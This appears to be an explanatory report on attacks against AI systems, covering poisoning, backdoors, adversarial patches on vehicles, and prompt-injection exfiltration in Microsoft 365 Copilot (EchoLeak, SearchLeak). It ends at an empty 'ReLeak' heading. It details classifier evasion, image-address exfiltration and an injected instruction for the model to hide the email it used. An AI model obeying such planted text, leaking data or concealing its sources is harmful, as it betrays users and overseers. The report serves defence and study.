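# Cyber operations against AI systems, and how reliance on AI widens the attack surface

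## What can be attacked in an AI system

Attackers can target an AI system as well as use one as a tool. Its core is a *model*, a program that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The learned numbers that determine this behaviour are the model's *weights*. An *AI system* is the model together with its data sources, software, hardware, connected tools and human operators. Its *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can influence the system, take something from it or stop it. Some of these points exist in any computer system, but others exist only because part of the system learned its behaviour, and researchers call the study of these adversarial machine learning.

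Attacks on AI systems predate chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attacks through training data to 2006, when the target was software that wrote signatures for computer worms, and 2008, when it was a spam filter. For a long time the attackers were mostly academics. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), the report of a July 2022 workshop held by centres at Georgetown and Stanford universities, still described attacks on modern models as having mostly occurred in research settings.

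By 2026 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, was updating its public catalogue of attacks on AI every month. The catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), sorts attacks under sixteen tactics. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a single project with industry partners added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The length of the catalogue does not show that attacks are common, but each technique is graded by the evidence behind it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the grade Feasible covers techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting. The grades above it are Demonstrated and Realized.

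Attacks on AI should be distinguished from attacks that use AI. A criminal who has a chatbot write a convincing email to hospital staff is using AI. If the criminal instead hides an instruction in a document so that the hospital's AI assistant sends patient records to an outside address, the AI is the target. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers attackers' use of AI. The company, which makes the Claude models, examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and classified their owners' methods using ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computers and networks. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preliminary draft of guidelines, has separate headings for securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting attackers who use it. NIST draws the three as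 overlapping circles. A hijacked assistant, for example, is both a target and a tool for the attacker. MITRE's catalogues have also begun to overlap. In October 2026, MITRE added techniques to ATT&CK that its *Updates* (2026) label "AI-focused and AI-enabled".

### From the training data to the doctor

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that reads referral letters and patients' records, including scans, consults the hospital's treatment guidelines, and proposes how urgently each patient should see a specialist. It can also draft messages and order tests through the hospital's software. A doctor approves its proposals. The hospital took a general-purpose language model from a developer and adapted it with its own past cases. Vassilev and colleagues note that, with models that generate text, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application.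 No single organisation is likely to see the whole attack surface.

The developer's part begins with text from a vast number of public web pages, which anyone can publish. A training set is often only a list of addresses from which each developer downloads the content afresh, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace its content. The list's publisher can guard against this by issuing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, for each item, but this does not protect against text that was malicious from the start. The hospital's past cases are a much smaller entry point, open to anyone who can write in the records, such as an employee or an intruder with an employee's password. *Data poisoning* means altering what a model learns from or retrieves so that its later behaviour serves the attacker.

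During training, the main risks come from the code and the people who run it. An attacker who controls the source code could alter the learning procedure or one of the free software libraries it depends on. A dishonest supplier could deliver a model with a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The backdoor could remain after the hospital adapts the model, since Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived this kind of further training.

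Training produces files that contain the model's weights, which are numbers. Attackers can copy the model if they can read these files, or replace it if they can overwrite them. Even routine handling carries some risk. Engineers store weights at lower precision to run a model on cheaper machines, and researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after this compression. A hospital that tested only the full-precision version could miss harmful behavior in the compressed version it runs.

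Once the hospital switches the assistant on, outsiders can reach its inputs. If patients can describe their symptoms to it on a booking page, attackers can use that page too. They can alter an input so that the model produces a wrong result, which is called *evasion*. They can also ask questions meant to extract what the model learned, or send requests that take unusually long to compute.

For each question, the assistant also fetches passages from letters, guidelines and records and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives the question and the passages as one stream. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of such applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. As a result, a sentence in a referral letter can work as an instruction. *Prompt injection* means placing instructions in text that a language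 model reads so that it follows the attacker. It is *indirect* when the text arrives in an email, web page or file.

The harm the sentence can do depends on the tools connected to the assistant. Because the assistant can send messages and order tests, it is an *agent*. MITRE notes that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. Security engineers have long used the term *confused deputy* for a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) applies the idea to agents. The attacker does not need to steal the hospital's credentials because the assistant already holds them.

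The doctor is the last part of the system. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, an early primer for policymakers, counted people among the safeguards of a well-designed system, since a person may notice an odd recommendation and override it. But people can only check what reaches them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant for a security team which, after reading planted text, downgrades a serious incident and never passes it to a human analyst. A hospital's assistant could similarly mark an urgent referral as routine, and the doctor would see nothing odd, at least until the patient got worse.

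### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Cybersecurity specialists sort harms into three categories, which Lohn applied to machine learning. *Integrity* means a system's data and outputs are what they should be, and an attack on it causes errors. *Confidentiality* means only the people entitled to information can get it, and an attack on it causes a leak. *Availability* means the system works when users need it, and an attack on it slows or stops the system.

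Confidentiality is the least intuitive of these for a learned model, because the model can reveal information about its training records even after they are deleted. Lohn imagines a company that trains a diagnostic model on patients' answers and then destroys its copies of them. Models are often overconfident about cases that match their training data, so an attacker who enters John Doe's details and sees unusually high confidence may conclude that Doe's record was in the training set. If the set consisted of cancer patients, his presence in it would reveal his diagnosis.

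Vassilev and colleagues keep the three headings but write "privacy" where most security engineers write "confidentiality". For generative models they add a fourth aim, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a model, for example to obtain dangerous instructions. The person harmed by misuse may have no connection with the hospital.

Most types of attack can serve more than one aim. The table follows NIST's taxonomy where possible, with examples from the hospital. It also introduces two terms. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, which corresponds to what Lohn called model extraction. A *supply-chain attack* compromises a supplier or component to reach everyone who uses it.

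| Attack type | Integrity | Confidentiality | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An altered scan makes the model miss a tumour | – | – |
| Prompt injection | A planted sentence turns an urgent referral into a routine one | The assistant sends records to an outsider | The assistant gets stuck on a long, pointless task |
| Data poisoning | The model learns or retrieves false advice about a drug | Mainly by way of a backdoor | Accuracy falls so far that the hospital stops using the assistant |
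| Backdoor | A trigger phrase changes the recommendation | A trigger phrase makes the assistant reveal records | – |
| Distillation | – | A rival imitates the developer's model from its answers | – |
| Supply-chain attack | A supplier's model arrives with a backdoor | A tampered library copies out patient data | A tampered update stops the software |

A dash marks a combination that is unusual but possible. Lohn notes that evasion can also be used to attack confidentiality and availability. Theft of the weight files also belongs under confidentiality, and it mainly harms the developer.

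### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

No hospital can defend its assistant equally well against every attack in that table, and most attackers could carry out only a few of them. A *threat model* describes the attacker the defender has in mind by stating what that attacker wants, what they know about the system, and which parts of it they can access.

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. The attacker knows the system completely in a white-box attack, and knows almost nothing in a black-box attack, using the interface as a customer would. Anything in between is gray-box. Vassilev and colleagues also list separate capabilities an attacker may have, including control of the training data, the source code, the model's weights and documents that the model will read. The most limited capability is *query access*, the ability to send inputs and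 see the outputs.

An attacker who has a model's weights can do much more than one who can only query it. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output, test attacks in private as often as the budget allows, and retrain the model to remove its refusals. Because the owner sees none of this, MITRE describes such offline preparation as difficult to mitigate. Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives everyone this access. An attacker with only query access must send every attempt to a machine the owner controls, and the owner can log the attempts, limit their number or close the account.

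An attacker who can only query a model can still learn about how it works. Lohn wrote in 2020 that observing a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and outputs could be enough to determine how a model works. Attacks on large language models have recovered less. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that used only queries to recover the width of commercial models' internal layers and the weights of one layer. They also cite other work according to which exact extraction is impossible. But an attacker may not need the target's own weights, because inputs developed to attack a published model can also work on closed ones.

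How much an attacker needs to know about an AI system depends on the attacker's aim. Lohn took a photograph of a Georgetown University building, which an image classifier labelled a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence, and made changes too slight to see until the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence. The program needed no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second, but Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier. Lohn judged that the altered picture would have a good chance of causing some mistake in unknown classifiers, but that making them label it a triceratops would be harder. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to make the hospital's assistant unreliable needs to know less than someone who wants to put a particular patient at the bottom of the list.

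A report that researchers have "broken" a model means little unless it states the threat model. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, which researchers make to test a system against the worst case. A hospital should perhaps worry more about an attacker who has neither the model's weights nor an account, such as the sender of a referral letter, whose only access is through that document. MITRE's levels of model access cover such attackers. They range from full knowledge of the internals to access to the physical surroundings in which a system collects its data, and they include indirect access through a product that uses AI.

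### Learned flaws and software bugs

Suppose a tester discovers that the assistant marks any referral containing a certain innocent-looking phrase as routine. In ordinary software, a programmer would correct the faulty line of code, and the vendor's patch would remove the flaw from every machine that installed it. The assistant's error instead comes from the combined effect of an enormous number of weights, none of which is wrong by itself. Musser and colleagues trace these flaws to the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. That makes them hard to predict before training is complete, and hard to find afterwards, because nobody can test every possible input.

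Retraining is the closest equivalent to a patch. It can be very expensive and can make the model worse on benign inputs, and Musser and colleagues add that in some cases it may not be feasible. It also doesn't reliably remove the flaw. Some backdoors survive further training, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a mathematical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it, so training that only makes the behaviour rarer does not rule it out.

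That result shows that a successful attack exists, but not how long an attacker would have to search for it. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing models with simulated attacks, because they say it can raise the effort required beyond what would-be attackers are able or willing to make. Lohn compared these flaws to flaws in hardware, which are also notoriously hard to fix. The comparison seems fair and useful for correcting the idea that AI is the only technology with flaws that can't be patched.

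People can also disagree about whether something is a flaw at all. Musser and colleagues use the example of sunglasses, which make it harder for a face-recognition system to identify the wearer, to show how blurred the line is between an attack and normal behaviour. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which a wrong output counts as a successful attack only if an adversary had a feasible way to cause it under a stated threat model and it defeated a purpose the system was meant to serve. Since a model may answer the same question differently at different times, the evidence may have to be a success rate. Flaws may also differ between the developer's model and a version that a hospital has adapted, so a warning from the developer could be irrelevant to the hospital or miss the hospital's own problem.

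Poisoning and evasion also differ from most people's picture of a cyberattack because, as Lohn stressed, neither requires a break-in. The malicious referral letter arrives the way all referral letters do. The assistant can put patients in the wrong order while the servers, passwords and databases are all intact, so an intrusion alarm has nothing to detect.

The hospital could limit the damage from the phrase that the tester found by adding a fixed rule that chest pain is always urgent, removing the assistant's power to write to outside addresses, and having a doctor read a sample of the routine pile. Musser and colleagues expected that operators would often leave a model with known flaws online and concentrate on limiting the damage. Vassilev and colleagues similarly advise designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious people can and will produce malicious output. Rules and permissions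 are ordinary code, which a programmer can inspect and correct, but they do not repair the model and protect only against mistakes that somebody anticipated.

### Ordinary weaknesses

An attacker may also ignore the model and target the systems around it. The assistant runs on servers and depends on passwords, databases, cloud accounts and plug-ins, each of which can fail in familiar ways. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue mainly that testers must look beyond such failures, but they concede that in many systems these will remain the most important route in. Only two of the sixteen tactics in ATLAS, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI. The others, such as reconnaissance, credential access and exfiltration, are familiar from ordinary intrusions.

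A hospital that uses AI has to trust datasets, models from other companies and plug-ins that connect the model to other programs, as well as the usual software libraries. Vassilev and colleagues point out that reviewers can often read open-source code to look for vulnerabilities, but may have no comparable way to audit a file of model weights.

Conventional security weaknesses can combine with weaknesses a model learned in training. For example, an attacker who could only query an assistant might steal an administrator's password to the server that holds its weights. The attacker could then copy all the weights and use them to work out privately which inputs the assistant will misjudge, even after the password is changed.

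## Inputs that fool recognition systems in vehicles and weapons

Evasion attacks on cars, drones and guided missiles often try to fool the system that interprets camera images, either to hide a vehicle or to make one object pass for another. This is easy for an attacker who has the model's weights and can edit the image directly, but much harder for one who can only change the scene in front of the camera. Experiments have produced conflicting success rates for these physical attacks.

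### The arithmetic of a small change

Let x be the input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and let y be the right answer. The model f turns x into an output, and a loss function L measures how wrong that output is. The attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i.

The limit ε caps the change to each number, which keeps the overall change too faint for a person to notice. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version that replaces ε with a set of permitted changes, so it also covers stickers.

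The simplest model multiplies each input i by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score. Changing input i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. If a score above zero counts as detecting a tank, an attacker who wants to hide the tank lowers every input with a positive weight by ε and raises every input with a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the score, and together they lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

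A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the mean absolute weight is 0.05, the absolute weights add up to 500. An attack with ε = 0.01, a hundredth of the range from black to white, therefore moves the score by 5. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic curve, a fall from 3 to −2 reduces the probability of a tank from 95 per cent to 12 per cent. Random noise of the same strength would have little effect on the score, because the changes mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.05, random changes of plus or minus 0.01 would typically move the score by about 0.05, a hundredth as much as the attack. A model can therefore classify grainy pictures well and still misclassify a picture that an attacker has altered.

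Modern image recognisers respond to small input changes roughly as a linear model would, so an attacker can use the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to each input, in place of the weights. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (Sen, 2026) describes the two standard gradient methods. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε, while projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Attackers can apply the same idea to files that a malware detector scans or to sensor readings in an industrial plant.

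### Transfer from one model to another

Attackers who lack the target's weights can run the calculation on a substitute, such as a published model for the same task, and hope that the result transfers to the target. The linear case shows why this can work. Suppose the target's weights have the same sizes as the substitute's, but the same sign on only 60 per cent of the inputs. Those inputs move the score by 3 in the attacker's direction and the others move it back by 2, so the attack shifts the score by 1 instead of 5. Transfer needs only partial agreement, which two models that learned the same task from similar pictures often have.

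Wang, Lau and colleagues tested whether a patch designed to fool one car detector would also fool others. They computed a patch for car roofs against a pre-trained model, then tried it on a version they had trained further with 780 pictures from a camera above a side street. That version's average confidence in the cars fell from 0.96 to 0.36, below the usual 0.50 threshold for reporting an object. With patches of random dots, confidence stayed between 0.78 and 0.90 for most versions, so covering part of the roof cannot explain the drop. The attack carried over poorly to a much smaller detector of a newer design, whose confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55.

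### Printing the attack

A patch on a car roof can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it covers only a small part of the image. It also has to work at distances and angles that the attacker does not control. Researchers usually optimise the patch for its average effect over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation. They also add penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for fine detail that the camera would blur.

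In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) built physical limits into the optimisation of their decals. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure how their printer reproduced them, and they kept the decal small enough for one flat panel of a vehicle. When each pixel of an aerial picture covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide, so the camera cannot capture most of the detail in a design of 256 by 256 dots. In simulation, neither of their two main decals raised the failure rate of any object detector by more than 2.6 percentage points over a control decal of the same size. The failure rate of some models that label every pixel rose more, by up to 12 points. The researchers detected no effect with printed decals, but the test could not rule out a success rate below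 13.3 per cent, so the decals may still have worked as well as the 12.1 per cent predicted in simulation.

Attacks that work best in digital tests may not work best when printed. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that digital strips placed around a car cut the detector's confidence by 86 per cent, against 73 per cent for a patch on the roof. The order reversed in physical measurements, which Woo and Lee credit to an earlier study. From about 40 metres up, printed roof patches left between 20 and 34 per cent of the original confidence, while the strips left 43 per cent for one car and 75 per cent for another. Light also mattered. In drone pictures taken over a car park, a roof patch left 21 per cent of the confidence in shade, but 51 and 75 per cent in two tests in the sun.

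The viewing angle alone can decide whether a camouflage pattern hides a vehicle from a detector. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports simulated tests of patterns that cover nearly the whole vehicle. With one older pattern, a detector's score for finding the vehicle was 93 out of 100 at ground level, compared with 98 for normal paint. From 45 degrees above, the score was 10.5, compared with 85 for normal paint. The researchers attribute the difference to uncovered parts such as the tyres, which are strong cues for a detector but disappear from view at steep angles.

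When Wang, Lau and colleagues attached printed patches to the roofs of cars in a side street, a pre-trained detector's confidence dropped from 0.83 to 0.01. But their camera did not move and they left out partly hidden cars, so the attack was easier than it would be against a moving drone.

### Stop signs and four commercial cars

Researchers have published many attacks on traffic-sign recognition, but few had tested them on cars that people can buy. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the camera, computing each against two substitute recognition models. They put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs, then drove past at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park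 on sunny afternoons.

That gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute, and they ran each one three times. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Two of the 30 attacks worked (6.67 per cent), whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent for transfer to unfamiliar models. Both successful attacks used the stop sign on the same car, and both worked on all three runs. This is a serious flaw in that car, but none of the attacks worked on cars in general.

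The researchers suggest that one cause is the cars' memory of signs they have detected. They showed the cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must succeed at every moment of the approach. If an attack works 90 per cent of the time and the car has ten independent chances to recognise the sign, the sign stays hidden throughout the approach only 35 per cent of the time. Making a false sign appear is much easier because the attack needs to succeed only once. When the researchers rescored earlier hiding attacks this way, some success rates reported as 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

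Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the car that failed had memory. The slow speed may also have helped the cars by giving their cameras more time to read each sign.

### Disguised boats

Hiding from a camera helps less when the defender has a second sensor. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) studied cameras that guard a port against uncrewed boats carrying explosives. The attacker could put a computed patch on the hull, and either knew the detector fully, knew only its general type, or had only an unrelated substitute to work with. The patches hid the boat in at most 29 per cent of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less. None of the 420 configurations made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless.

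That difference matters when a port also has radar. If a patch hides a boat from the camera but the radar still tracks it, a simple check for mismatches raises the alarm. A boat that passes for a fishing vessel does not trigger that alarm, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model to disguise it. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage in attacks on ships, and some of the boats carried dummies in place of a crew.

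Reifschneider proposes comparing what the camera reports with how the boat moves. If the camera identifies a pleasure boat but it heads straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, it is suspicious. In simulated attacks from within four nautical miles, a check on how fast such boats were closing on the port flagged 94 to 95 per cent of direct approaches, while a check on speed alone flagged 12 per cent. An attacker can stay under the limit by going slowly, but then needs at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles. A boat that turns towards the port at the last moment may leave the defenders about one minute to respond. The study did not test a patch on a real boat, and instead of radar data it used recorded ship-transponder tracks with simulated attacks added. Its figures are therefore better for comparing defences than for predicting how well they would protect a port.

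### The tyres on Russian bombers

A satellite photograph from August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber with car tyres laid across its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Later pictures showed tyres on other aircraft. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion of AI in Washington that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

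The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented Moore's remarks as official confirmation of the outlet's own theory. An image-matching seeker takes infrared pictures in the last stage of a missile's flight and compares them with a stored library of targets. It gives off no signal and radio jamming does not affect it, so breaking up the aircraft's outline would be one of the few ways to confuse it. The theory is plausible because Ukraine had received Storm Shadow missiles, which carry such a seeker, and Russia had recovered one fairly intact. But in the quoted remarks, Moore talks about computer vision models and never mentions missiles. A seeker that compares pictures with a library need not contain a learned model, so the tyres may be meant to confuse an older technology than the one Moore had in mind.

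Some observers thought the tyres might physically protect the aircraft against drones, and The War Zone said in its earlier analysis that they could have another purpose. Nobody has published a measurement of their effect. Moore named no model and gave no error rate, and there is no public count of missiles that missed because of tyres. Someone with the right seeker could test how often it recognises the same aircraft with and without them.

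The tyres also differ from both ordinary camouflage and computed patches. Ordinary camouflage makes an object hard for both people and machines to pick out from its background, but people easily recognised the tyre-covered bombers in the satellite pictures. A computed pattern exploits what a model has learned, and *VFACamou* (2026), a proposal for clothing that hides soldiers from drones, notes that people easily spot such patterns. There is no sign that Russia calculated where to put the tyres. If they do fool a learned model, it is probably because few of its training pictures showed aircraft covered in tyres.

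Moore was discussing how to fix that kind of failure. Users can label pictures of aircraft with tyres on their wings and retrain the model. But if retraining takes six months, Moore said, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day.

### Defences and their costs

In *adversarial training*, engineers compute the most damaging change to the training pictures at each step, as an attacker would, and then adjust the weights so that the model recognises the altered pictures correctly. This often makes the model worse on ordinary pictures. Wang, Lau and colleagues cite losses of up to 20 per cent in accuracy, and a 36 per cent fall in the detection score of one object detector. When they tried the method on their own small set of pictures, training was unstable and the results were bad in every setting.

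A *certified bound* is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer. For the linear model above, the proof takes one line. If the score is 6 and the largest possible shift is 5, the score cannot fall below zero. Large networks need more elaborate methods, such as randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many noisy copies of a picture and combines the answers. Wang, Lau and colleagues call this method impractical for object detection because it takes thousands of runs per frame. At 25 frames a second, even 1,000 runs per frame would mean 25,000 runs every second. The proof also covers only faint changes spread over the picture. In their tests, a patch of random dots lowered the smoothed detector's confidence to 0.46.

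The researchers' own defence requires fewer resources. During training, they black out the background of the pictures and paste random patches onto the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the rest of the car. The detector's confidence on clean pictures was 0.92, slightly below the 0.96 from ordinary training. Against patches optimised to beat each defence, its confidence was 0.62, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the alternative defences. With printed patches it was 0.75. A better-tuned attack reduced confidence to 0.48, just under the usual threshold. Motion blur lowered confidence in cars without any patch to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinarily trained detector.

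Other defences try to find the patch and remove it before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports tests with printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels. One leading method of this kind had done well on digital pictures but fell behind many others in these tests because it sometimes mistook people for patches.

*Sensor fusion*, or combining sensors, means that an attacker must deceive all of them consistently. One drawback is false alarms. Reifschneider's combined checks on speed and approach wrongly flagged 4.9 per cent of harmless boats overall and 12.3 per cent of recreational ones, so a harbour that 100 pleasure boats approach in a day would get about 12 false alarms. In research that Reifschneider cites, corrupting one sensor misled the combined system even though the others were correct, so adding sensors does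 not guarantee safety.

### GARD and SABER

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on these attacks. DARPA (2019) introduced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), with the example of an altered stop sign that a model misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences protected against specific attacks that their designers already knew about, and GARD was meant to develop defences that worked against a wider range. It also produced tools for testing defences, including Armory, a testbed that runs them repeatedly against a range of attacks and draws on an existing software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (DARPA, 2021).

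By March 2024 GARD was winding down. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and requested no further money for the programme. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise. The article gives no success rates, and state-of-the-art defenses may still be weak, since the Pentagon described current techniques as brittle in its own budget documents.

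The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests complete military systems instead of developing defences for models. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers usually test attacks in simulation or under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. SABER therefore uses a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy and may combine physical objects, manipulated inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

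Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that the team must consider several sensors at once, including cameras and laser ranging on the ground vehicle and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. Each exercise has four experiments, and the programme scores the red team by

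R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a normalised scale, and the θs are weights that add to one. The goal is to raise R by 40 per cent between the first experiment and the last. R also rises when an attack becomes quicker or cheaper to prepare, so the red team could reach that goal without doing more damage.

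The public record so far consists mostly of plans and contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The announcement gives no test results, and DARPA's page describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

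## Emails that make an office assistant leak data: Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work by searching their mailbox, calendar, files and chat history and passing what it finds to a large language model, which writes the answer. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email, and Copilot may later retrieve that email. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers at two companies showed several times that an outsider's text could make Copilot send confidential data out of a company. The attackers could mostly write ordinary sentences, without having to compute a pattern as they would to fool a camera.

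### Instructions and data in one stream

Like the hospital's assistant, Copilot is open to indirect prompt injection because its model receives the user's question and the retrieved content, in this case an employee's question and emails, as one stream. The model writes its answer by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Nothing in this procedure separates commands from material to work on. Developers can label the emails as data, but the labels are also tokens, and the model usually but not always follows them.

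*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so the database can never interpret that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from other text.

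Attackers can steal data through an injected instruction only if the assistant reads untrusted text, has access to private data, and has some way to send that data out. An office assistant meets the first two conditions by design.

Attackers often get the data out through a web address. To display a picture, a browser requests it from a server by its address, which can contain almost any text. If Copilot's answer includes a picture whose address ends in a password, the browser sends the password to the server as part of the request, without the employee having to click on anything.

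### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found the first of these attacks in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. They published the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), describes how the attack bypassed several protections in sequence. It was a *zero-click* attack, meaning the victim did not have to open the email or follow a link. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

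Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how researchers got past a classifier, a separate trained model that Microsoft used to stop injected instructions before they reached Copilot's language model. They phrased the instructions as if they were meant for the email's recipient and never mentioned AI. This was evasion, like the patches on car roofs, but it used wording instead of a computed pattern.

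Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's retrieval works, but many retrieval systems turn each passage into a list of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A short email would match only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one, divided into supposed guides to staff induction, leave and other office subjects, and repeated the instructions in each part. In their demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

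The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information it had access to and put it in the address of a picture. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company directs the model to data from inside. Two more protections should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed links written in an alternative format. Copilot's web page also let the browser load pictures only from approved sites, so the researchers looked for an approved site that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did this only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Microsoft Teams service did it without any action by the victim.

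The email also contained an instruction not to cite it as a source, so nothing in Copilot's answer pointed the victim to it. Ravia's team knew of no setting that a company's administrators could have used to prevent the attack. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

### SearchLeak

A year later, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a one-click attack by the security company Varonis. The victim received a link to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that check for suspicious links would not block it. Copilot's search page, like many others, accepted a query as part of its address, but Copilot treated the query as instructions. It searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into a picture's address. Email titles sometimes contain one-time security codes.

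This was prompt injection, but the malicious text arrived in the place where the employee's own request belongs, not in a retrieved email as in EchoLeak. Even a model that perfectly separated the user's requests from retrieved data would have followed it.

Copilot had a protection that made the browser treat any picture code in an answer as plain text, but it took effect only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it had already requested the picture by the time the protection took effect. The list of approved sites included Microsoft's search engine Bing, which can fetch a picture from any address to search for similar ones. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address.

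Published severity ratings for SearchLeak vary widely. Taler writes that Microsoft gave it the maximum rating of critical, which TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* converted to ten out of ten. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it at 6.5 because the victim has to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, assuming no action was needed. Taler's description includes the click, so 6.5 seems better founded.

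Microsoft patched SearchLeak in early June 2026. According to The Next Web, the company had patched Reprompt, a similar attack on the consumer version of Copilot, that January, five months after Taler reported it. Taler was surprised that the same technique worked on the business version, which was supposed to have extra safeguards.

### ReLeak

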